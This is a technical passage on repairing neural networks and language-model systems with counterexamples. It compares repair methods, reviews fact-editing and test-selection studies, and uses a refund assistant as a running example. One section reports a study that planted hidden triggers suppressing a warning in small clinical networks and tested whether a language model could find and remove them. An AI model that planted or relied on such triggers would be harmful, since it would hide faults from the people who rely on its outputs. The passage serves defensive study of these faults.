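Using a solver can avoid this uncertainty when the repair changes only the last layer. The earlier layers then produce fixed numbers for a given counterexample, so the output is a weighted sum of them. In the small network, with *a*, *b* and *c* as the new numbers in the last layer, the condition for *x* = −3 is 2*a* + 2*b* + *c* ≤ 0. Each additional counterexample adds another such condition, and a linear-programming solver finds the smallest change that meets them all or shows that no change can. This is the simplest case of the minimal modifications that Goldberger and colleagues compute.

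Changing an earlier layer is harder because the new weights can switch later neurons on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by using the old weights to decide which neurons are on and the new weights to calculate their values. The conditions stay linear, so the solver can guarantee a correct output for every chosen input. However, the repaired system has to keep both sets of weights, so it is no longer an ordinary network.

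A local patch leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction that applies only near the failure. You et al. describe how REASSURE, a method that Fu and Li published in 2022, does this for networks whose neurons output either 0 or their weighted input. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. In the small example, the boundaries are at −4 and −7/3, so the failing input −3 lies in the middle region. REASSURE calculates a correction for that region, then adds a supporting network to confine it there. The output for 1 would stay at −8. The patch would also leave the output of 42 for the input −5 unrepaired, because that input lies in the region below −4.

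Calculated repairs suit small networks with a few known failures, especially when the team must be certain that those failures are gone. They also require the network to have a suitable structure. REASSURE, for example, needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, so it worked with only two of the five image classifiers on which You et al. tried it.

### Rewriting a program with a language model

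A prompt or a piece of code has no weights for a solver to adjust, so engineers ask a language model for a new version and test it. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds world models in Python this way. Each program predicts the text an agent will see after an action in one of seven environments, including a maze, a web shop and the word game Wordle.

A language model writes the first version of the program from logged runs. A validator then replays a separate set of logged runs, compares the program's predictions with the text that appeared, and sorts the failures by type. The program may fail to load, fail to parse a text, update its record of the situation wrongly, or describe a correctly recorded situation in the wrong words. Every failure adds at least 1 to the program's score, and more serious types add more, so a lower score is better.

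For each repair, the language model receives the current program, a short diagnosis of the most common problem, and the 16 highest-ranked failures, each with its input, expected output and actual output. The model returns a complete replacement program instead of a list of edits. The system requests several replacements in each round (four, judging by the reported number of calls) and replays all of them on the full validation set. It accepts the best one only if the score falls, or if the score stays the same and the number of failures falls. The system therefore rejects a replacement that fixes the 16 displayed failures but does more damage elsewhere.

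In the maze, the first program marked the game as over whenever the text contained the word "Success", which appeared in the opening instructions. The accepted repair tightened this check and kept the record of nearby walls when a move was blocked. Errors on the validation set fell from 127 to 109.

With the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B, repair reduced the total errors across all seven environments from 17,510 to 3,741. Errors fell from 3,472 to 24 in a simulated science laboratory, but only from 475 to 446 in Wordle. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the total fell only from 6,132 to 5,409. Bai and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the first program, but DeepSeek's first programs had fewer errors than those of the other two models they tested. No program reached zero errors with any model.

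The acceptance rule compares only total errors, so it can hide newly broken cases. The fall from 127 errors to 109 could mean that the repair fixed 18 cases and broke none, or that it fixed 40 and broke 22. Those 22 new failures may not matter much in a program that predicts text, but they would matter a great deal in an assistant that makes promises to customers, and the engineers would want to see each of them.

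The choice of score matters too. Bai and colleagues also tried adding a table of exact texts from the training runs. This raised the overlap between predicted and actual wording from 0.57 to 0.69, but agents that used the program to choose their actions succeeded in 72.9% of episodes, down from 76.4%. A team that judged changes only by wording overlap would have counted this as an improvement.

### Sixteen methods compared

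Most papers on network repair test one method on networks that its developers chose. You and colleagues ran 16 methods under the same conditions on five image classifiers, which ranged from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for photographs in 1,000 categories. They used separate images to repair the networks and to judge the repairs. The average results depend on how much of the network a method changes.

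| What the method changes | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken (share of all images) | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

Methods that retrain the whole network corrected the most errors but also broke the most correct answers. The two percentages have different bases, which makes the damage easy to underestimate. On 1,000 images, a network that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors. At its average rates, whole-network repair would correct about 15 of them and break about 19 correct answers. A network that is 65% accurate makes 350 errors, so repair would correct about 52 and still break about 19 correct answers. These figures are rough, since the averages combine very different networks, but they show that a good network is harder to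 repair because it has few errors left to correct and many correct answers to lose.

A repair can also break many answers while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Editable Training, which changes the training objective to make later corrections easier, fixed 36.49% of errors and broke 12.39% of answers. On a network that is 65.5% accurate, as one of the five was, that would mean 126 answers corrected and 124 broken in every 1,000. Accuracy would barely change, even though a quarter of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

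Gentler methods broke less. The table gives averages for five of them, though not every method ran on every network.

| Method | How it repairs | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| VERE | Adjusts neurons within limits set by a verifier | 0.06% |
| Arachne | Searches for better values for a few weights | 0.48% |
| DeepRepair | Continues training on images altered to resemble the failures | 0.48% |
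| Apricot | Moves the weights towards those of smaller models that were right | 2.25% |
| I-REPAIR | Trains the weights most involved in the failures | 4.05% |

Cautious repair can leave errors in place. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, broke almost nothing, but it fixed nothing on four of the five networks. Of 63 combinations of method and network, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those used whole-network methods.

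The methods were also much less effective on larger networks. Apricot corrected over 70% of errors on the 8-layer digit network and raised its accuracy by 1.18%. On a 69-layer network it corrected 2.62% of errors, and on the 249-layer network it lowered accuracy by more than 10%, which You and colleagues counted as ruining the model. Arachne and similar searches corrected at most 0.34% of errors on the 249-layer network. Continued training on selected or altered images remained more effective there. All of these networks were far smaller than a modern language model.

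You et al. measured two kinds of damage that neither accuracy nor a count of broken answers would reveal. One is a loss of robustness, meaning that small, deliberate changes to an image cause errors more easily. HUDD, which groups a network's failures and retrains it on typical examples, gave some of the best gains in accuracy but reduced robustness on every network. You et al. suspect that HUDD overfits to a small number of failures. Any repair based on counterexamples may carry the same risk, because counterexamples are usually few.

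The other is a loss of fairness. They measured how differently the network treated two groups of people or images, with 0 meaning no difference. 3M-DNN, which extends Goldberger and colleagues' minimal modifications to several layers, worsened this measure by 44.06% on a set of face photographs, though the difference rose only from about 0.020 to 0.029. Other methods reduced the difference.

One remedy is to run the old network alongside the repaired one and average their confidence in each answer. In the example that You et al. report in detail, this and similar combinations reduced all three kinds of damage and kept accuracy fairly high. However, this requires running two networks for every input, and one of them still has the original fault.

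### A language model that edits weights

Repairs that change only a few weights are attractive because an engineer can read them. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested whether a language model could write such repairs directly. Their small networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network takes eight numbers, such as dose limits and organ volumes, and classifies a request as suitable for automated planning or needing a specialist. Four written rules define which requests need a specialist.

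The researchers planted a flaw in each of 18 networks by altering the training data. Twelve networks ignored one of four rules, three applied a dose threshold in the wrong place, and three contained a hidden trigger that suppressed a warning. For each network, Claude Opus 5.5 received the four rules and the network's 433 weights as text, with no data and no way to run code. It identified the flaw in 16 networks, including all 15 without a trigger, and its edits removed all 16 flaws.

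On about 420,000 test requests, 14 of the 16 repairs broke no correct decision. The other two, both for the misplaced threshold, broke 2 and 18. Nusrat and Nusrat compared these edits with three other repairs. One was a short script that received the name of the broken rule and wrote a detector for it into little-used neurons. The other two were forms of fine-tuning, which continued training from the existing weights on 200,000 correctly labelled requests.

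| Repair | Flawed networks repaired | Weights changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53 (median 3) | None in 14 networks; 2 and 18 in the others |
| Script | 18 of 18 | Not reported | None in 12 networks; up to 5,074 in the others |
| Fine-tuning, constant step size | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538 (median 32) |
| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114 (median 3) |

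Knowing which rule is broken is not enough for a safe repair. The script used the right diagnosis every time but still broke correct decisions in a third of the networks, because it did not check for side effects. Fine-tuning on the original schedule was the most dependable method here. It took about three seconds, repaired even the networks with triggers, and broke very few correct decisions despite changing nearly every weight. It needed labelled data, but this was easy to produce because the four rules fit in a few lines of code.

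The number of changed weights was a poor guide to the damage. When the language model ran out of time on one network with a trigger, the researchers made it give a final answer. It picked the wrong rule as the cause and changed a single weight, which left the trigger in place and broke 1,181 correct decisions, all on requests that needed a specialist and would no longer have reached one. In another forced answer, it changed two weights in a network that had no flaw and broke 2,018 decisions.

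Some of the successful repairs would also have failed in use. The language model sometimes wrote weights of 100,000 or more, which worked in the arithmetic of the main test. Many systems use 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory, and in that format most of these repairs produced numbers too large to represent. The score became undefined, and the network sent every request to automated planning. Engineers therefore have to test a repair with the numerical format and software that the live system uses.

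These results come from very small networks, and the flaws in the 15 networks without triggers were visible in single neurons. Nusrat and Nusrat found that simple statistics, chosen with the types of flaw in mind, located the same 15. Testing all the networks against the written rules took 0.4 seconds and separated the flawed from the healthy. The language model's contribution was a repair short enough for a person to check.

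### Many edits to one model

Repairs that each do little harm can add up to serious damage when a team makes hundreds of them to the same model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *REPAIR* for edits that each change a single fact in a language model. They made between 1 and 1,000 edits, then asked the model about all the edited facts and asked unrelated questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

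The table shows four methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of edited facts that the model answered correctly, followed by the share of unrelated answers that did not change.

| Method | 1 edit | 30 edits | 120 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85% / 99% | 61% / 68% | 22% / 4% | 1% / 1% |
| MEMIT-M | 84% / 99% | 73% / 95% | 70% / 82% | 63% / 62% |
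| GRACE | 97% / 100% | 96% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 93% / 100% |
| REPAIR | 94% / 100% | 93% / 87% | 76% / 100% | 68% / 89% |

ROME rewrites weights in a chosen layer. After one edit, 99% of unrelated answers stay the same, but after 120 edits only 4% do. The model also gets most of the edited facts wrong by then, so later edits have undone earlier ones. A team that tested only its latest edit could miss this decline for a long time. MEMIT-M, designed for large numbers of edits, degrades the model much more slowly but still changes 38% of unrelated answers after 1,000 edits.

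GRACE stores corrections outside the model's weights and retrieves them when a matching question arrives. It protects everything else by applying each correction very narrowly. But when the researchers reworded the questions, it answered only 36% of them correctly after one edit and 8% after 1,000.

The REPAIR method also stores edits separately, tests them after each batch, and removes and retrains the groups with the most errors. After 1,000 edits, it had the best combined score for edited facts, reworded questions and unrelated answers. Its developers ran the comparison, so independent tests would be useful. They also tested an edited model on a general exam covering 57 subjects, and its score fell from 65.9% to 63.3% after 100 edits. That is about 26 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions, though the developers describe the change as slight.

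Correcting a fact is a narrower task than repairing a rule violation, so the exact figures may not carry over, but they are a reason to avoid applying one repair on top of another. Because the optimisation problem measures the change from θ₀ and includes every stored counterexample, a team can keep the original weights and calculate one new repair for the whole list each time it grows. This takes more computation than another small edit, and nobody in this comparison tested whether it would prevent the decline.

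### Choosing between the retriever and the date reader

The telephone company's engineers collect 200 past requests that the old assistant handled correctly and run them with each new module separately. A case is newly broken if the old implementation handled it correctly and the new one does not. Because replies vary, the engineers again require at least three wrong replies in five runs before they count a request as broken. If each request had a 1% chance of a bad reply for reasons unrelated to the module, a single run of all 200 would produce about two false breakages.

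The new retriever breaks 2 of the 200 cases, and the new date reader breaks 9. On the original failure, the retriever succeeded in 80% of its 100 runs and the date reader in 70%, a gap too small to show which is better. The newly broken cases also favor the retriever. If both modules were equally likely to break a case and no case was broken by both, 11 broken cases would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2 only about 6.5% of the time.

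The engineers also have to consider how common the original failure is. Suppose 5% of requests resemble the one of 20 August, the assistant handles the rest correctly, and the 200 cases are typical of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, the results would be:

| New module | Requests corrected | Requests broken | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 35 | about 10 | about 25 more correct |
| Date reader | 30 | about 43 | about 13 fewer correct |

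The date reader would make the assistant worse overall, even though it fixes the original failure. At these rates, the new retriever is worth installing if more than about 1.4% of requests resemble that failure, and the date reader if more than about 7% do. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. A wrongly promised refund costs the company money, while a wrongly refused one deprives a customer of money she is owed.

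The engineers therefore read the broken cases as well as counting them. Both of the retriever's cases are questions about the former refund policy, which the assistant can no longer answer because the retriever leaves out the old page. All nine of the date reader's cases involve purchases from a partner shop that writes the month first. One customer bought a phone on 3 August, which the shop recorded as 08/03. The new date reader takes this as 8 March, so on 20 August the purchase appears to be 165 days old instead of 17, and the assistant refuses a refund the customer is entitled to.

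The engineers install the new retriever. They keep the old date reader, which still misreads dates written day first, and start on a version that chooses the date format based on which shop wrote the record. Before they install that version, they will have to rerun the 200 cases with the new retriever, because a module that breaks nothing in the old system may still break something in the new one.

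## Keeping the counterexample set across successive implementations

The telephone company has replaced its retriever and will soon replace its date reader. Later it may switch to another language model or rebuild the assistant. Any of these changes can bring back an old failure, so the engineers need a record of past failures that outlasts each implementation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how teams without good tests find problems only in live use, where fixing one failure creates others.

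### What to store with each case

The record for the request of 20 August could look like this:

| What to store | Entry for the request of 20 August | What can make the entry obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Input and circumstances | The question, the eight context items, the date and the model's settings | Nothing, though a new system may need another format |
| Wrong output | A promise of a refund | Nothing |
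| Approved output | A reply that promises no refund | A change of policy |
| Rule that separates them | Refunds only within 30 days of purchase | A change of policy |
| Approval | The refunds manager's name and the date | Nothing |
| Minimal reproduction | The question with items 3 and 6 | A system that assembles its context differently |
| Suspected module | Retriever or date reader, as of August | A new architecture |
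| Versions and failure rates | Original system 90%; with the new retriever 20% | Nothing; each new version adds a line |

For each case, Castle and Rubeck store the input, both outputs, the rule, the approval and the resulting change to the written policy. They include the rule because one approved output can fit several rules. For example, refusing a refund on 20 August fits both a 30-day limit and a policy of never giving refunds.

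Engineers have to keep the current date in the case fixed whenever they rerun it. The original system read the purchase date as 6 July, so after 4 September the purchase would appear to be more than 60 days old, too old even for the superseded policy. The system would refuse the refund, and the failure would seem fixed although nobody had repaired it.

Chawla and Koul turn the recording of a failed run into a test. The test is a partial replay that runs new code at the steps a developer chooses and takes the results of all other steps from the recording. On six recorded failures, a full replay made no model calls and reproduced each run identically 20 times. The partial replays flagged every unrepaired failure and accepted the repaired versions and some harmless edits. Such tests take little compute, but they work only while the new implementation has the same recorded steps as the old one.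 A check on the number of calls to each recorded step guards against a mismatch.

The record should also include how the output was judged. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small language models on failures from live use. The system stores the judging model's criteria and the prompt settings with each failure so the evaluation can be run again after retraining.

The suspected module is only a hypothesis and should be recorded with a date. Suppose the company later replaces the retriever, the date reader and the language model with a single model that searches the company's files itself. The engineers can no longer give the model items 3 and 6 as separate pieces of context, but they can still put the old policy page and the customer's record into a test copy of the files, set the date to 20 August and ask the same question. They can still use the 30-day rule to judge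 whether the reply is acceptable. The old diagnosis is worth keeping as history, but an engineer who treated it as current would look for a fault in a retriever that no longer exists.

### Failures that change the written policy

Castle and Rubeck's method keeps a written policy alongside the code. They call it a sketch, after the incomplete programs used in CEGIS, and it can contain prose, tables, pseudo-code and open questions. A regression, meaning a failure under a rule already in the policy, requires changing only the code or the prompt. A counterexample that the operator accepts must also change the policy. If the policy stays the same, either the case was a regression or nobody has recorded what it showed.

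The request of 20 August falls under an existing rule, since the policy already set a limit of 30 days. For the customer who ordered a phone on 1 July and received it on 25 July, the policy doesn't specify which date counts. Once the refunds manager decides, a clause is added to the policy. Under Castle and Rubeck's definitions, only this second customer's case would enter the archive. The telephone company archives and labels both kinds, because a failure under an existing rule can also recur.

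The coding agent may add only the narrowest general rule needed to produce an accepted case's approved output. If the manager decides that the 30 days start on delivery, the agent may write that down, but it may not decide what happens when an order arrives in two parcels, because nobody has ruled on that.

The archive of accepted cases records where each rule came from, so it includes cases that no longer need regular testing. After a repair, a maintainer adds the new case to the regression set unless a case already there protects the same rule. With only one list, a team would have to either delete part of its history or keep running every old case.

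The coding agent receives the current policy, code and prompt, along with the local conventions it must follow and one failing case with the approved rule. It sees neither list. If its repair breaks an earlier case, that case becomes the next one to repair. The agent receives no new case until the active case and the whole regression set have passed two checks. One automatically compares the outputs with the approved ones. In the other, a person or a capable model compares each output with the written policy, which may cover points that the automatic comparison omits.

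From time to time, the team discards the code and prompts, has the agent rebuild them from only the policy and the local conventions, and runs the regression set on the result. If the agent can rebuild a working system only after reading the whole archive, the policy doesn't yet contain everything the team learned from those cases. The test would also be useful to the telephone company, because a new engineer or a new model may one day have to rebuild the assistant without anyone who remembers the complaints.

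### The CatSynth experiment

Castle and Rubeck demonstrate the method on CatSynth, a cat-recommendation program that uses invented data. The initial policy specified how to rank breeds by size, affection and fluffiness, but not how to handle rules about owners or notes that owners write about themselves. Castle and Rubeck prepared 14 candidate cases with approved outputs and revealed them one at a time to the coding agent, GPT-5.4-mini.

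Eight of the 14 candidates became counterexamples:

| Case | Output before the repair | Rule added to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner with an allergy | Persian | Apply strict rules before ranking by preference |
| Owner to whom five strict rules apply | Balinese | Recommend nothing if no breed satisfies them all |
| Note about frequent travel | No tag | Tag such notes "avoid needy" |
| Note with that tag | Balinese | Lower the score of very sociable breeds |
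| Owner to whom three milder rules apply | Abyssinian | Add up the effects of all milder rules |
| Same concern in a rule and a note | No tag | Tag the note, but count the concern once |
| Unknown allergy status | Persian | Refer the request to a person |
| Rule that the program cannot interpret | Persian | Refer the request and report the faulty rule |

The two cases about needy cats show how narrowly an accepted case applies. The travel note settled only which tag the prompt should produce. In the final run, one draft also made the tag affect the ranking before the next case had settled what that effect should be. The reviewer rejected the draft, although the automatic comparison could not have flagged it. The review also restored parts of the policy that the agent had dropped. Reviewers made mistakes too, including arithmetic errors, which someone had to correct before they became policy.

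Castle and Rubeck then compared three methods of passing lessons on to later implementations. Each method produced a program that passed all eight accepted cases. They tested these programs on 21 cases withheld from the coding agent.

| Method | What the coding agent starts from | Withheld cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay all cases | The initial policy and every accepted case | 14 of 21 |
| Rebuild from the policy | The revised policy, without the old code | 17 of 21 |
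| Keep the code | The revised policy and the existing code | 16 of 21 |

The revised policy did better than the raw cases, which fits the idea that a written rule covers more than the example that led to it. But the evidence is slight, because the experiment used one model, one order of cases and one run of each method, and Castle and Rubeck were testing their own method. A lead of three cases could easily be luck, since three tossed coins all land the same way one time in four. The scores in an earlier run without the policy review differed from these by one or two cases.

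That earlier run also provides the only figures on the work involved. Repairing the existing code meant changing 719 lines over the whole run, compared with 2,326 for rebuilding from the policy. The rebuilt program was shorter, with 228 lines and 70 decision points, while the repaired one had 298 lines and 110 decision points. Patching one case at a time seems to have left the code more tangled. But the first attempts at rebuilding broke seven cases that had passed before, and repairs to the existing code broke none. Even a reviewed policy can omit something, so a team that rebuilds from one needs the regression set to find the omissions.

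No method can recover a rule that the accepted cases never exposed. In the earlier run, the program with retained code failed two withheld cases that needed a tag for noisy breeds, because no accepted case had introduced that tag. When Castle and Rubeck gave the agent a complete policy at the start, it passed all 21 withheld cases after four calls. A team that already knows all its rules should write them down first rather than wait for failures to reveal them.

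CatSynth does not test whether a smaller regression set would have been enough, because Castle and Rubeck kept all eight accepted cases in it.

### Keeping the history in the prompt

A team can also show the repairing model every earlier failure. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) do this in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, where a language model writes programs that guide a planner, for example one that arranges blocks or plans deliveries. Each program estimates how far a situation is from the goal, and the planner always moves to a situation with a lower estimate. The program must therefore never lead the planner to a situation where no move lowers the estimate. A checker tests this on training tasks and stops at the first violation. The language model then receives the situation in which the program failed, along with every earlier program and its failure.

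The model needed an average of 3.4 programs per run across ten planning domains with three runs each. All 30 runs produced a program that passed the training checks. In 2,700 runs on other, mostly much larger tasks, the planner got stuck only once, but it ran out of time on many tasks.

Pereira and colleagues did not try the loop without the history, so how much it contributed is unclear. In one comparison, they replaced the counterexamples with a report of which task the program had failed to solve in time. When the planner could not backtrack, the resulting programs solved 412 of 900 tasks on average, compared with 623 for the original method. This supports using concrete counterexamples over scores, but it does not show whether keeping old failures helps. The longest run produced only 11 programs, a history short enough to fit easily into a prompt, but an archive that grows for years may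 not fit.

Showing a model its old failures also does not ensure that the next version passes them. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on inferring regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of text strings. After each wrong guess, a checker added strings that the pattern misjudged to the model's prompt. The models sometimes answered with a pattern that contradicted examples in the prompt. The researchers therefore tested each new pattern on all the stored examples and sent any that failed back to the model for another attempt before the checker looked for new counterexamples. Without this step, success on medium-difficulty patterns fell from 18 of 21 to 14 of 21.

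The telephone company's engineers could put all 40 cases from a growing archive into a repair prompt, but they would still have to run the assistant on those cases afterward. A repair model that has seen the cases may also produce a fix that works only for them. Castle and Rubeck avoid some of this risk by showing the agent one case at a time, although CatSynth does not directly compare the two ways of prompting.

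### Grouping related failures

A hundred complaints may come from five faults. Grouping the complaints by fault saves reading and testing, and can help the repairer see what the failures have in common.

Liu and colleagues replaced similar strings with a single description, so that "S2#run" and "S8#run" become "S", any digit, then "#run". With grouped counterexamples, the model found 18 of 21 patterns of medium difficulty, compared with 10 when the checker returned individual strings. It found 16 harder patterns with grouping and 11 without. The gains were smaller on a second set of patterns closer to those in everyday use. At the highest difficulty in that set, the model found 14 of 18 patterns with grouping and 11 without. Each result comes from one run per pattern.

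These groups are unusually reliable because the checker has the correct pattern and can confirm that every string in a group is misjudged in the same way. A group therefore contains more information than a few separate strings, which may explain much of the improvement. Engineers who group complaints about refunds have no guarantee that the complaints in a group all come from the same error.

Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, group failures by signature. Their agents design and test changes to recommendation models, and many of these experiments fail for reasons unrelated to the model. A program builds each signature from the recorded reason for the failure, the error message and the checker's findings. The same signature in different experiments suggests a recurring fault in the tools or instructions. In one case, a missing software library stopped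 a training run, much as a bug in the model's code would have. The repair changed the tool that classifies errors so that it would recognise a problem with the environment and allow another attempt.

Before accepting such a change, the system replays old failures together with cases that the tool had classified correctly. For changes to written instructions, it generates new outputs and separates development cases from withheld cases. The repairing agent may use the development cases while it works, but the system decides whether to accept the change using only the withheld cases. These include failures that the change should fix and successes that it should preserve. The repairing agent can't alter the withheld cases or the acceptance rules. If the same signature reappears after the change goes live, the system can reopen the investigation.

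The reported test of one revised instruction was weaker than this. Yang and colleagues generated plans for 40 inputs before and after the revision. The number of plans containing all the required elements rose from 15 (37.5%) to 38 (95.0%). However, failures on the same inputs had informed the revision, so the result shows that the new instruction corrected the known problem, but not how well it works on other inputs.

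A signature describes a symptom, and one symptom can have several causes. The signature "Promised a refund after day 30" would group the request of 20 August with that of the customer who bought her phone on 8 July. The first failure needed both the old policy page and the misread date, whereas either mistake alone was enough to cause the second. The engineers can organise the archive by signature, but they need to compare the minimal reproductions before treating two cases as duplicates. Even true duplicates are worth counting, because the number of complaints indicates how common the fault is.

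### Cases gathered against successive models

Researchers in natural language processing have built large collections of counterexamples by having people try to fool one model after another. For the dataset Adversarial NLI (ANLI, 2020), people wrote sentences to mislead a model that judges whether one text follows from another. The researchers then trained a stronger model with the new examples and repeated the process, for a total of three rounds. Dynabench, a public platform launched that year, extended the approach to other language tasks.

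*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports a longer series of 20 rounds. In each round, workers wrote 550 sentences about ten source texts under each of three conditions. Some workers had no model to fool, some faced a fixed model, and some faced a model that the researchers kept updating. The share of sentences that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant, while the share that fooled the updated model fell. The researchers stopped after 20 rounds because scores on their validation sets had begun to level off.

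The falling share suggests that the updates made the model harder to fool, at least with sentences about those ten texts. A sentence that fooled an early model may be easy for a later one, and the later model may have weaknesses that nobody looked for in the early rounds, so a team should record which model version each case was written against and keep searching for new cases after each update. The pass rate on these cases is a poor estimate of ordinary accuracy, because people chose them for their difficulty.

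The telephone company has to be careful when interpreting a drop in new failures. If its engineers archive ten in September and two in December, the assistant may have improved, or fewer people may have been reading its replies.

### Wrong labels and outdated rules

Difficult cases are more likely to have disputed labels. In the 20-round experiment, other workers checked every sentence's label, and the researchers discarded the sentences on which the workers disagreed. The discard rate was slightly higher for sentences written to fool a model than for the others. The company's own staff may also disagree about an unusual refund request, so one complaint handler's opinion isn't enough to make it a permanent test.

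The risk is greater when a language model writes the expected outputs. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines tests that models generated from code changes containing faults. The tests required the faulty behaviour for 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, and most of those faults (82.8% to 90.9%) remained until the end of the project history studied. A programmer who corrects such a fault sees a test fail and may undo the correction. For the same reason, the telephone company shouldn't save the current assistant's replies as approved outputs unless someone has checked them against the policy.

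Correct labels can also go out of date. Suppose that in January the company extends its refund period from 30 days to 45. The customer who asked 43 days after buying her phone was not entitled to a refund in August, but a customer who asked after 43 days now would be. An assistant that follows the new rule would fail the stored case. The engineers take it out of the regression set and write a new version with dates in the new year and a promise of a refund as the approved output. The archive keeps the old case with the 30-day rule. The case with a request made 74 days after purchase remains valid, since 74 days exceeds both limits.

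If each record names its rule, the engineers can search for every affected case. Otherwise they must reread the whole archive or wait for a correct assistant to fail.

A long series of passes doesn't justify retiring a case, because the fault can return. The Linux driver described earlier violated a lock rule, complied with it for one revision and then violated it again. A case can leave the regression set when its rule no longer applies or when another case would catch the same faults, but it should stay in the archive.

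### Selecting cases and paying for them

By the end of the year, the telephone company has 40 archived cases that are still valid. At five runs each, testing one candidate implementation on all of them takes 200 runs. The engineers sort the cases by rule and symptom and choose 12 for the regression set, which takes 60 runs per candidate. If they try ten candidates before they accept one, they need 600 runs instead of 2,000.

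How engineers should choose the 12 depends on what they want to learn. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of selecting tests for an agent without first running the agent on them. One method sorts tasks by observable features, such as the software project they concern, and picks from each category in turn. Testing GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 tasks selected this way from a benchmark of 500 programming problems cost $47 instead of $225, and gave an estimate of the overall success rate that was within 0.8 percentage points. On problems from programming contests, however, the method's median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

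When researchers chose the programming problems that a language model rated hardest, 53.0% exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of problems chosen at random. The same selection would badly underestimate the success rate because it contains too many hard problems. A team that uses one small set both to find failures and to estimate the success rate will therefore get misleading results for at least one of them.

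Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, use records of earlier runs to choose tasks. They group the tasks by how often earlier versions solved them, then select those on which the agent behaved most typically for the group. Running a tenth of the tasks took about a tenth of the computation and gave a median error below 5% in the estimated success rate. Random selection within the same groups sometimes gave estimates that were far off. One draw of 12 tasks contained only tasks that the agent solved, which gave an estimated success rate of 100%, when the true rate was 43% and the new method's estimate was 42%.

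Selecting typical tasks makes sense for estimating a success rate, but many archived failures matter because they are unusual. A method that favours typical behaviour might leave out the only case with a purchase date written in an unfamiliar order. Neither study measured whether a small set catches a particular case that has newly broken, although catching such cases is the main purpose of a regression set.

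*CASPER* (2026) proposes grouping regression cases and starting with the groups that a change is most likely to break. After a change to the date reader, the telephone company would first run the cases that contain written dates. This seems a sensible use of a small budget if the engineers can predict what the change will affect. With a new language model, they may have no reason to put any group first.

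An archive of failures also can't show when a repair breaks something that has always worked, because it omits those cases. The rejected date reader broke requests about purchases from a partner shop that writes the month first. The original assistant handled those requests correctly, so the archive would have contained none of them, and the date reader could have passed every stored case. *Pioneer Agent* therefore adds examples that the model already answers correctly. It samples them from each category and includes 30% to 100% as many successes as failures, or 12 to 40 successes for 40 failures.

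The engineers' earlier test used 200 such requests, and the date reader broke nine of them. A random sample of 12 of those requests would have included at least one of the nine only 43% of the time, and a sample of 40 would have done so 87% of the time. Sampling separately from each shop would ensure that the partner shop's date format appears. The engineers also store one of the nine broken requests in the archive, since it is now a known failure of a rejected candidate.

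Testing only the 12 selected failures can miss problems that the full archive would reveal. If a new implementation broke three of the 40 cases at random, there would be a 33% chance that none was among the 12. Careful grouping improves the odds when related cases break together, but it can also hide a failure. Suppose the engineers keep the request of 20 August as the only example of a late refund and leave out the one from the customer who bought her phone on 8 July. With the new retriever, the first request usually gets an acceptable reply, but the second customer still gets a wrong promise because the old date reader makes her purchase look 13 days old. The new implementation would then pass the regression set while still failing a case in the archive.

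The number of runs matters as well as the number of cases. With the new retriever, the request of 20 August still fails 20% of the time. If the engineers count a case as broken only after three wrong replies in five, this request will pass about 94% of the time. They could use the runs they save to repeat important cases. Running each of the 12 cases 16 times takes 192 runs, slightly fewer than running all 40 five times. A failure that occurs 20% of the time would then appear at least once 97% of the time, compared with 67% in five runs. The engineers would still have to decide how many wrong promises they can accept.

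The company decides to run the 12 cases on every candidate and all 40 on the one it intends to install. For ten candidates, this takes 800 runs, 40% of the number needed to test every candidate on all 40 cases. If the final test finds a failure that the 12 cases missed, the engineers add that case to the regression set and resume the repair.

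## When the loop stops and what a clean pass proves

The telephone company's engineers resume the repair whenever a test finds a failure, so they could go on forever. For some simple models, a proof shows that the loop must stop. Whether it must stop for neural networks is mostly an open question, and for an assistant governed by rules in prose there is no formal statement to prove. When the loop stops, what the engineers learn depends on what the last test covered.

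### Which loops must end

Boetius and colleagues analyse the loop under two assumptions. The first is that the repair step picks the weights that do best on a chosen measure, such as training error, among those that obey the rule on every stored counterexample. The second is that the verifier returns the worst remaining violation. The table gives their results, and the last row does not rely on the second assumption.

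| What the loop repairs | Inputs the rule covers | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | A bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| A single neuron | A fixed range for each input | Yes |
| A neural network | A bounded set | Unknown |
| A neural network | An unbounded set | No |
| Any of these, with a verifier that returns any violation | Any | No |

The first two results also require a linear specification, meaning that the score used to judge whether the outputs are acceptable is a weighted sum of those outputs plus a constant.

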